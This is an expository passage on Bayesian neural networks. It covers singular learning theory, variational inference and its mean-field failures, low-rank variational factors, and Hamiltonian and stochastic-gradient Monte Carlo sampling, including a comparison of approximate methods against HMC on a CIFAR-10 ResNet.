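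### Where the expansion breaks down

In textbook theory, if the data determine every weight, each posterior standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Each weight then adds a penalty of ½ log n, so a model with d weights has a total penalty of (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion, a common formula for comparing models, uses this penalty.

Neural networks violate the assumption. One example is the two-layer linear model f(x) = w₁w₂x, with inputs of 1 or −1, noise variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on both weights. If the best-fitting slope is exactly zero, all the weights on the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 fit equally well. The lines cross at the MAP estimate, where the second derivatives of the loss are all zero. One can still calculate the exact evidence, and the table shows how far its logarithm falls below the log-likelihood of the best fit.

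| Cost in nats | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (d/2) log n | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Neither counting weights nor the Laplace approximation describes a posterior shaped like a cross. Counting weights greatly overstates the model's complexity. The Laplace approximation adds no complexity penalty, because it uses the curvature of the loss at a single point, and the curvature there is zero.

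The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. In it, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) sets out, the evidence has the expansion

−log p(D) = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

where Lₙ(w₀) is the mean training loss at the true weights w₀. The learning coefficient λ replaces d/2. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues λᵢ.) The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1.

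The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as their expected loss is required to be closer to the best possible. The prior probability of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. In a regular model, those weights form a small ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume in d dimensions is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Flat directions make the volume larger and λ smaller.

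To calculate λ exactly, one changes variables around a point until the excess loss is a product of powers, u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ and so on, and the change of volume is another such product with powers h₁, h₂ and so on. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the coefficient at that point as the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The excess loss of the two-layer model is proportional to w₁²w₂², which already has this form, with k₁ = k₂ = 2 and h₁ = h₂ = 0. Both ratios are ½, so λ = ½, and m = 2 because they tie. The two leading terms give a penalty of 2.4 nats at n = 10,000 and 4.3 at n = 1,000,000. Each is about 0.8 nats below the exact value, and the bounded term accounts for the difference.

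The learning coefficient λ also controls generalisation. The negative log evidence is the sum of the losses from predicting each example using the previous ones, so its expected increase from n to n + 1 examples is the expected loss on the next example. The λ log n term increases by about λ/n, so the posterior predictive has an expected excess loss of about λ/n, measured as a KL divergence from the true distribution. In a regular model it would be d/(2n). For a million weights and 50,000 examples, that formula gives 10 nats per example, which is far too high for a ten-class problem, where uniform guessing has a loss of only 2.3 nats. Regular theory doesn't apply at that size, and a much smaller λ is one possible reason why large networks can still generalise.

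Determining how small λ is for a real network is much harder. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) derives values for deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks, and explains that the general calculation is difficult because the best weights are not isolated points. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) plots the known values for random deep linear networks with up to 800 hidden layers, most of which are singular. For networks like modern image classifiers, researchers have to estimate λ numerically near a trained solution, usually by sampling.

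The theory also describes a fixed model with more and more data, while most large networks have more weights than training examples. Its λ/n result assumes the exact posterior and does not apply to a Gaussian around one point. The theory therefore explains why exact averaging might generalise well, but does not show that the Laplace approximation does.

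## Variational inference

Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions q(w), usually Gaussians, for the one that minimises KL(q ‖ p(w | D)), the KL divergence from q to the posterior. It fits the centre and width of q together, whereas the Laplace approximation first finds a peak of the posterior and then measures its width.

### The evidence lower bound

Nobody can evaluate this divergence directly, because the posterior contains the evidence p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule shows that the evidence only adds a constant:

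KL( q ‖ p(w | D) ) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(D | w) − log p(w) ] + log p(D)

Rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) ) + KL( q ‖ p(w | D) )

The left side doesn't depend on q, so minimising the divergence from the posterior is the same as maximising the rest of the right side. That part is the ELBO, or evidence lower bound:

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) )

KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is at most the log evidence, and the two are equal only when q is the posterior. Germain and colleagues derived the negative ELBO from a PAC-Bayes bound.

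The expected log-likelihood measures how well networks drawn from q fit the training labels. The KL divergence penalises q for moving away from the prior. The table uses the earlier regression with one weight, unit prior and noise variances, and three examples at x = 1 with an average label of 2. It keeps the mean of q at 1.5 and changes only its standard deviation. The misfit column gives the expected increase in the summed loss from the noise in the weight.

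| Standard deviation of q | Added misfit | KL from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 2.63 |

The minimum is at 0.5, which gives the exact posterior because this posterior is Gaussian. In a neural network, no Gaussian matches the posterior. The divergence has q as its first argument, so it heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, and the best q therefore tends to fit inside a single peak.

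### The price in bits

Minus the ELBO is also the total description length in the method of Hinton and van Camp, with the misfit as the cost of sending the corrections and the KL divergence as the cost of sending the weights. It isn't obvious that a noisy weight should cost only this much, since the sender still has to transmit some particular value. Their "bits back" argument explains it:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from q, to within a small tolerance t.
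2. The sender transmits w using a code designed for the prior, at a cost of −log t − log p(w).
3. The receiver uses w and the corrections to recover the labels, then runs the same learning algorithm as the sender and obtains the same q.
4. From q and w, the receiver works out the random bits. There are −log t − log q(w) of them, and they count as a refund because the sender could have put another message there.

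On average, the number of bits sent minus the number recovered is KL(q ‖ p), and the tolerance cancels. Under a standard Gaussian prior, sending a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 to within 0.001 takes 11.5 bits. The receiver recovers 8.7 bits, so the net length is 2.8 bits. In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.

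This explains regularisation fairly concretely. Fitting noise in the labels usually requires precise weights, and the extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in the corrections than it adds to the weights. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to sending all weights at one fixed precision, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits". It penalises the size of the weights but ignores how precise each one needs to be.

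They could calculate the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a sampling method that works for most architectures. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), made the method's gradients unbiased and extended it to non-Gaussian priors. The resulting algorithm is called Bayes by Backprop.

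### Bayes by Backprop

The usual choice for q is mean-field: every weight has its own Gaussian distribution, with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, independent of all the others. To keep sᵢ positive, the algorithm trains an unrestricted number ρᵢ and sets sᵢ = log(1 + exp(ρᵢ)). One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number εᵢ for every weight.
2. Form the weights wᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢεᵢ.
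3. Run the network with these weights and compute F = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w). The average of F over many draws is minus the ELBO.
4. Backpropagate as usual to get gᵢ = ∂F/∂wᵢ.
5. Change mᵢ by a small step against the gradient gᵢ + ∂F/∂mᵢ.
6. Change ρᵢ by a small step against gᵢεᵢ / (1 + exp(−ρᵢ)) + ∂F/∂ρᵢ.

Because the random numbers εᵢ don't depend on mᵢ or ρᵢ, these gradients are correct on average. The loss affects the width through the product gᵢεᵢ. Where the loss is linear, gᵢ is constant and the product averages to zero. In a valley, noise in either direction leads uphill, so the product is positive on average and the update narrows the distribution. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the narrowing stops when 1/sᵢ² equals 1/σ² plus the curvature of the summed loss averaged over q.

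For that prior the KL term has a closed form:

KL( q ‖ p ) = Σ [ log(σ/sᵢ) + (sᵢ² + mᵢ²)/(2σ²) − ½ ]

The mᵢ² term is ordinary weight decay applied to the means. The remaining terms sum to zero when sᵢ = σ, and their sum grows as sᵢ falls below σ.

Mean-field inference stores two numbers per weight. For ResNet-50 that is 51.2 million numbers. Blundell and colleagues report that each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. (Dropout itself has an interpretation as variational inference, which *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) extends in order to make variational training more efficient.)

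With M minibatches per pass through the data, the obvious choice is to include 1/M of the KL term in each step. Blundell and colleagues instead put about half of the term in the first minibatch, a quarter in the second and so on, so the later minibatches included almost none of it.

They tested the method on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers. Besides a Gaussian prior, they tried a mixture of a broad and a very narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. The table gives test errors.

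| Units per layer | No regularisation | Dropout | Variational, Gaussian prior | Variational, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
| 800 | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1,200 | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

Variational training with the Gaussian prior was no better than ordinary training. The improvement depended entirely on the mixture prior, which also had three settings to tune on validation data. At 1,200 units, the mixture prior and dropout differed by four misclassified digits out of 10,000.

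Learning the prior's settings by gradient descent on the same objective made the results worse. Blundell and colleagues explain that the prior's few settings adapt much faster than the millions of weight distributions, so the prior fits the poor initial weights and then keeps them from moving far.

### Why weight noise favours flat regions

Training with noisy weights regularises even if one throws away the noise afterwards and predicts with the means. Let L(w) be the summed training loss and H its Hessian at the mean m, and suppose the noise ε has mean zero and covariance Σ. In a second-order expansion of L(m + ε), the linear term averages to zero and the quadratic term ½ εᵀHε averages to half the trace of HΣ:

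E[ L(m + ε) ] ≈ L(m) + ½ tr(HΣ)

The extra term is small where the loss is flat. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, but the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in each of two weights at one solution and 10 in each at the other. Adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each weight raises the expected loss by 10 at the sharp solution and by 0.1 at the flat one.

Variational inference can reduce the noise at the sharp solution, but the KL term charges for the extra precision. If a weight has curvature h, the best variance is 1/(h + 1/σ²), and the combined cost of noise and precision is

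½ log(1 + σ²h)

With σ = 1, the penalty for the two weights is 6.9 nats in the sharp solution and 2.4 in the flat one, so the sharp solution would have to fit the data 4.5 nats better to make up the difference. The penalty formula is the precision part of the Occam factor from the Laplace approximation, where it helps compare solutions after training. In variational inference, it also affects which solution training finds.

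Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises the worst nearby loss instead of the average:

minimise over w the value of max L(w + e), over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

In practice, each step of sharpness-aware minimisation moves a distance r up the gradient, computes a new gradient there and applies it to the original weights, so it takes two gradient computations. Near a minimum, the worst-case penalty is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, while equal noise in all weights gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. The two penalties can therefore rank minima differently. For example, a minimum with curvatures of 100 and 0 has a lower noise penalty than one with curvatures of 60 and 60, but a higher worst-case penalty. Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps r fixed and returns a single network, so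 it has no KL term and no posterior to average over.

Flatness alone can't explain generalisation, because it depends on the coordinates. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can change the curvature of the loss but not the function. If the noise is rescaled with the weights, the expected loss also stays the same. Only the KL term differs between the two versions, so any preference for one over the other comes from the prior.

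### Pruned hidden units

Mean-field inference characteristically underfits by leaving hidden units unused. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on Boston house prices and found that 39 of the units had no effect on the output. The approximate posterior over these units' outgoing weights was concentrated near zero, and the one over their incoming weights had reverted to the prior.

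Switching off a hidden unit can reduce the total KL term, which has a closed form. Under a standard normal prior, holding the unit's outgoing weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives that weight a KL of 4.1 nats. The unit then has no effect, so its 13 incoming weights can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. If each of them previously had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this removes 5.8 nats, in addition to the outgoing weight's previous KL.

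Leaving the outgoing weight at the prior would reduce the KL penalty further, but the unit would then add random noise to every prediction. The exact posterior can avoid most of that noise because its weights can be correlated, so that errors from one unit cancel errors from another. Kobialka and colleagues found such correlations in their long simulations. Mean-field training treats the weights as independent, which rules out this cancellation, so it has to switch units off.

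During training, the objective kept improving while the fit to the training data first improved and then got worse, which indicates underfitting. To rule out a bad model or a bad starting point as the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior and started the variational means at the true weights. Training still pruned many units, though fewer as the number of examples rose from 5 to 100.

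They also compared three nested families of q on six small regression problems. The smallest adds noise of a fixed size, the middle one (mean-field) learns the size of the noise for each weight, and the largest has a full covariance matrix within each layer. The table gives test NLL, with HMC results from an earlier study.

| Data set | Fixed noise | Mean-field | Full covariance per layer | HMC |
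|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 | 2.27 |
| Concrete | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 | 2.72 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Power | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.70 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Yacht | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 | 1.62 |

The richest family did worst on every data set, even though it includes the other two and so can get closer to the posterior for any given prior. Trippe and Turner attribute this to pruning, which fixed noise prevents. But the comparison isn't clean, because they tuned the prior separately for each method. They also couldn't use a technique for reducing gradient noise with the full covariance matrices, so the richest family's poor results may partly reflect worse optimisation. On the energy and yacht data, fixed noise and mean-field inference also beat HMC, so a closer match to the posterior would not necessarily have helped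 there.

Graves presented pruning more favourably, as a way to shrink networks and sometimes improve generalisation. When Blundell and colleagues removed the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation, the MNIST error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Trippe and Turner regard such results as a symptom of the same fault, though it evidently does little damage to accuracy on MNIST.

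### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that some mean-field networks cannot express an obvious kind of uncertainty. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. For any input r on that line that is closer to the origin than both,

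Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both clusters of training data, it can't exceed 0.14 anywhere in that stretch between them, however wide the gap. The main reason is that, for fixed incoming weights, independent outgoing weights vᵢ give the output a variance of

Σ Var(vᵢ) · relu(aᵢ(x))² + constant

where aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i. Each term is a convex function of x, so their sum can't bulge upwards between two low points. Correlated weights would add negative terms and remove this restriction.

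The theorem concerns the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot help. It also covers other methods that use independent Gaussians, including diagonal Laplace approximations and probabilistic backpropagation. This may be why probabilistic backpropagation gave such narrow error bars across the gap in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior has the same defect by fitting a 50-unit network to two clusters of points. HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical predictions, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them. The missing uncertainty was therefore due to the approximation rather than the model.

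It can be harmful when a method uses uncertainty to decide what to learn next. One experiment, on a ship propulsion data set of 11,934 examples, started with five labelled examples and repeatedly added the one with the highest predictive variance, 50 times in all. The table compares the test errors with those from adding examples at random. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Exact, infinite width: random | Exact: chosen | Mean-field: random | Mean-field: chosen |
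|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network picked no examples at all from many of the clusters nearest the origin.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

More hidden units can make mean-field inference worse. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The proof assumes Gaussian label noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, and it holds for any fixed data set and any depth.

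A linear network is enough to see the mechanism. Let

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ vⱼuⱼx

with M hidden units and unit Gaussian priors, and suppose the data require an average output of 1 at x = 1. Under a mean-field posterior the average of vⱼuⱼ is the product of the two means, so these products must sum to √M. By the same inequality that turned two squared penalties into an L1 penalty, the means then cost at least √M nats. That is 10 nats for 100 units and 100 nats for 10,000. The benefit in fit is the same at both widths, so beyond some width it is no longer worth the price.

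Correlating the weights gives a far smaller KL divergence. If vⱼ and uⱼ each keep their prior distribution but have a correlation of 1/√M, the average output is also 1, and the total KL divergence is about half a nat at any large width.

The general proof uses the same bound on the KL divergence. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution and has zero KL divergence, so the KL divergence of the best q can't exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, and that improvement has a limit that doesn't depend on the width M. With the KL divergence bounded, the effect q can have on the average output shrinks like 1/√M.

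In an experiment with two labels of −1 and 1, the average prediction of networks with more than 1,000 units was within about 0.01 of zero. Wider networks fitted worse on all the small data sets that Coker and colleagues tried. ReLU networks also fitted worse as they got wider, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even under the prior, and Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that an extremely wide ReLU network can fit by using these averages.

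The theorem's bounds are of little use for networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, they become useful only when the width is much larger than the square of the number of examples, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. One response is to give the KL term less weight. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) show in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that in very wide two-layer networks, the fit and the KL term balance only after suitable rescaling.

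### Can depth make up for independence?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the mean-field assumption is much less restrictive in deep networks. They prove that deep networks with independent weights can produce distributions over functions similar to those of shallower networks with correlated weights. One reason to expect this is that multiplying two matrices with independent random entries gives a product whose entries depend on shared factors and so can be correlated.

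Foong and colleagues agree that good mean-field posteriors exist for deeper networks. They prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any continuous predictive mean and variance over a bounded region. In their construction, one unit in the second layer computes the predictive mean. Another computes the desired standard deviation and passes it through an outgoing weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

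Maximising the ELBO may not find such a posterior, however. In their two-cluster experiment, deeper mean-field networks were still often ten times too confident between the clusters. When they started training from a posterior with the right uncertainty, optimising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The overconfidence is therefore due at least partly to the objective, not only to the variational family.

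*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more favourable case. On synthetic data, a network with three layers of 100 units showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC, while a one-layer network showed little. Farquhar and colleagues judge success by accuracy on large classification problems and by distances between weight distributions, whereas Foong and colleagues compare predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior. A deep mean-field network can therefore do well on ImageNet and still approximate the exact posterior poorly.

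### Too wide where the data lie

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that mean-field inference often overestimates uncertainty for predictions on familiar inputs, although textbooks usually warn that it underestimates uncertainty.

They studied linear regression, where both posteriors have exact formulas. If the exact posterior has covariance C, the best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean, and the variance of each weight is one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix C⁻¹. Suppose there are two weights with unit prior variance and nine training examples with unit noise variance, all with inputs (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The posterior precision is then

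[[10, 9], [9, 10]]

The data determine only the sum of the two weights. The exact posterior variance is 1/19 in the direction (1, 1) and 1, the same as under the prior, in the direction (1, −1). Mean-field inference uses only the diagonal entries of the posterior precision matrix, which are both 10, so it gives a variance of 0.1 in both directions.

| Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
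|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data | 0.053 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Across the data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean-field posterior has 1.9 times the variance of the exact posterior where the data lie and a tenth of it elsewhere. These two ratios average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds in general over the principal directions of the exact posterior, so too little variance in some directions always means too much in others.

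Their main theorem concerns test points that resemble the training data. If all weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. With N examples, noise variance τ², prior variance σ² and mean-field covariance S, the difference is

average of (xᵀSx − xᵀCx) = τ²/(Nσ²) · ( tr C − tr S )

The right side can't be negative, because mean-field inference never overestimates the variance of an individual weight. Its underestimates of weight variance therefore cause it to overestimate the predictive variance on familiar inputs. In the example, the predictive variance at x = (1, 1) is 0.200 instead of 0.105.

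High dimensions make this much worse. If the same amount of information is spread evenly over 1,024 weights, each diagonal entry of the precision is only 1.02. The mean-field variance along the data is then 0.98, nearly as large as the prior's, while the exact variance is still 0.053. In simulations of this kind, Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field average had a far worse test NLL than the MAP estimate, even though the model was correct and exact averaging worked well.

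Multiplying the mean-field variances by a constant below 1 corrects predictions along the data but makes predictions across it even more overconfident. On real regression problems with 500 fixed nonlinear features, the best constant was below 1 for ordinary test points, but it was always larger for inputs outside the training range, and often above 1.

The theory covers only models that are linear in their weights. The preliminary evidence for neural networks is a sine-curve fit using IVON, a mean-field optimiser for deep learning, in which a network of width 512 was much less certain at the data than one of width 16. The toy network's diagonal Laplace approximation was also too uncertain at the training inputs and too confident away from them. Its variances are those that mean-field inference would give if the posterior were exactly Gaussian. Foong and colleagues saw the same pattern in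 their two-cluster experiment, where mean-field networks were somewhat underconfident at the clusters and very overconfident between them.

### Low-rank factors

All of these failures come from ignoring correlations, so the natural remedy is a family of distributions that includes some. The difficulty is to do this without storing an enormous covariance matrix. Toure and Stephens use the factorisation behind their PAC-Bayes bound, W = ABᵀ, where A and B have r columns, and train the factors with Bayes by Backprop. The entries of A and B are independent, but the weights aren't. For two weights in the same row i,

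Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢₗ) = Σₖ Var(Aᵢₖ) · E[Bⱼₖ] · E[Bₗₖ]

Weights that share neither a row nor a column remain independent. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 15 needs 60,000 variational parameters, compared with 2 million for mean-field inference.

They tested this on a small transformer, the architecture used in language models, which they trained from scratch to label film reviews as positive or negative. The last column is the probability that the sampled networks disagree more on a random news article than on a random film review.

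| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | NLL | Detecting news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.9 million | 81.2% | 0.490 | – |
| Mean-field | 19.8 million | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank, r = 16 | 1.5 million | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Five-network ensemble | 49.6 million | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 |

The low-rank version recovers most of the accuracy that mean-field inference loses, with 13 times fewer parameters and about a third of the training time. But an ordinary network is still slightly more accurate and has a lower negative log-likelihood.

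The results were similar for predicting deaths in intensive care. The low-rank network was best at recognising unfamiliar patients (newborns, after training on adults), scoring 0.802 against 0.770 for mean-field inference and 0.738 for the ensemble. But its test NLL was worse, at 0.433 compared with 0.401 for mean-field inference and 0.284 for a single ordinary network.

These comparisons don't show how much the correlations contribute. Restricting W to rank r changes the model as well as the approximation, because it rules out most weight matrices and replaces the prior on W with one on its factors. A low-rank network without any weight uncertainty might also have beaten the full mean-field one.

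Toure and Stephens also trained five low-rank networks separately on the film reviews and averaged their predictions. The NLL fell from 0.523 to 0.415 and the ECE from 0.166 to 0.054. The five networks had about 7.5 million parameters in total. Each network's predictions were already averaged over its own variational posterior, so much of the useful uncertainty seems to come from differences between separately trained solutions, which a distribution fitted around one solution doesn't capture.

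## Posterior sampling and what it shows about generalisation

Laplace approximations and variational inference fit a distribution of a chosen shape, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods don't assume a shape. They generate a sequence of weight vectors, randomly modifying each one to get the next, under rules that make the share of vectors in each region approach that region's posterior probability over a long run. The average prediction of the networks with these weights gets closer to the posterior predictive as the run gets longer, so very long runs are the best available evidence of what the Bayesian model itself predicts.

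### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A simple MCMC method proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it. This method explores a space with many dimensions very slowly. HMC uses gradients to make distant proposals that still have a good chance of acceptance. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced HMC in physics in 1987, and Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces its first statistical use to his own work on neural networks.

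The method simulates a ball rolling over the surface M(w), the summed loss plus the prior's penalty. The ball has a position w and a momentum r, and its total energy is

E(w, r) = M(w) + ½‖r‖²

HMC samples w and r together from a density proportional to exp(−E), as *Deep Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) sets out. This density is the product of exp(−M(w)), which is proportional to the posterior, and a Gaussian in r. Discarding r therefore leaves samples from the posterior. One iteration has three steps:

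1. Draw a new momentum r from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion with many leapfrog steps of size ε. Each one changes r by −(ε/2)∇M(w), then w by εr, then r by −(ε/2)∇M(w) at the new position.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(E_old − E_new)). Otherwise, count the old position again as the next sample.

Exact motion would conserve energy, so every proposal would be accepted. Leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, and the third step corrects for the error. Suppose a single weight has a standard Gaussian posterior and starts at w = 1 and r = 1. One leapfrog step of size 0.5 moves w to 1.375 and raises the energy from 1 to 1.028, which gives an acceptance probability of 97%. With a step size of 1.5, the probability is 78%. The energy error also grows with the number of weights, so large networks need very small steps.

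### Langevin dynamics and minibatches

With only one leapfrog step per iteration, HMC becomes Langevin dynamics. Substituting η = ε²/2 gives the update

w ← w − η∇M(w) + √(2η) z

where z is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is gradient descent with weight decay. The noise keeps the weights moving around the posterior instead of settling at a peak.

Each update still needs the gradient over the whole data set. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, estimates it from a minibatch of B examples:

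g(w) = −(N/B) Σ ∇log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) − ∇log p(w)

SGLD puts g(w) in place of ∇M(w) and usually omits the accept-or-reject step, because calculating the change in energy would take a full pass through the data. This introduces two biases. For a single weight with a Gaussian posterior of variance 1/h, the samples have variance

(1/h) · (1 + ηs²/2) / (1 − ηh/2)

where s² is the variance of the minibatch gradient. The numerator contains the bias from gradient noise and the denominator the bias from the missing correction. Both make the samples too spread out, and both vanish as η approaches zero.

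If the model is correct, s² is roughly hN/B near the best weights, so gradient noise inflates the variance about N/B times as much as the missing correction does. With N = 40,960 examples, batches of B = 80 and ηh = 0.001, gradient noise inflates it by 26% and the missing correction by 0.05%.

Momentum can speed up exploration, but simply running HMC with minibatch gradients doesn't work. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, showed that the result can be arbitrarily bad. Gradient noise keeps adding energy to the momentum, so their method, SGHMC, adds friction to remove it:

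r ← (1 − a) r − ηg(w) + √(2(a − b)η) z, then w ← w + r

Here a is the friction and b, often set to zero, is an estimate of the noise that the minibatches already introduce. Apart from the added noise, this is SGD with a momentum of 1 − a.

Cyclical versions, from Ruqi Zhang and colleagues in 2020, vary the step size as η = ½η₀(1 + cos πt), with t going from 0 to 1 in each cycle. Large steps early in a cycle move the weights to a new region, and small steps later sample that region with less bias.

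Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that the missing correction usually matters less than a bad starting point or too few samples. An experiment by Izmailov and colleagues supports this for small step sizes, but omitting the correction did great harm at a larger one. They ran full-data HMC on CIFAR-10 without the correction and recorded how often it would have accepted a proposal. Increasing the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0001 reduced the acceptance rate from 72% to 22%, but the test NLL rose only from 0.331 to 0.341. At a step size of 0.0005, the NLL was 0.895.

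### A near-exact posterior for a ResNet

The early evidence for sampling came from much smaller problems. Neal got good results with large networks on small data sets, and he and Jianguo Zhang won a feature selection challenge at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2003. Their entry combined Bayesian neural networks with another Bayesian method, Dirichlet diffusion trees. It also relied on reducing the number of inputs beforehand, so the win doesn't isolate the effect of posterior averaging.

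Izmailov and colleagues came closest to a clean test on a modern network by using HMC to sample the weights of a 20-layer ResNet trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Because batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, they replaced it with filter response normalisation. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function to raise HMC's acceptance rate. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood.

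They set the length of each simulated path to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with that standard deviation, this would be exactly long enough to make the new weights independent of the old ones. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needed a gradient over all the images. One sample took about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips).

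They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs (passes through the training data), enough to train about 120,000 networks for the ordinary 500 epochs each.

The table compares the predictions of HMC with those of several methods that need less compute than HMC. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. In the HMC row, both measures compare one chain with the other two chains combined.

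| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 |

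An average over HMC samples is 6.2 percentage points more accurate than a single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples are worse than SGD solutions, so the improvement comes from averaging.

Mean-field inference gets less than half of this gain, so a study that used only mean-field inference would have greatly underestimated what the model can do. The ensemble gets about four-fifths of the gain with roughly 1/2,400 of the computation that HMC uses. A single SGLD chain gets nearly all of the gain.

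Methods with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. Cyclical SGHMC is as accurate as HMC, but its class probabilities differ from HMC's more than separate HMC chains differ from each other. The preconditioned version, which adjusts the step size for each weight, is slightly closer to HMC in total variation than the deep ensemble is, but it is less accurate than the ensemble.

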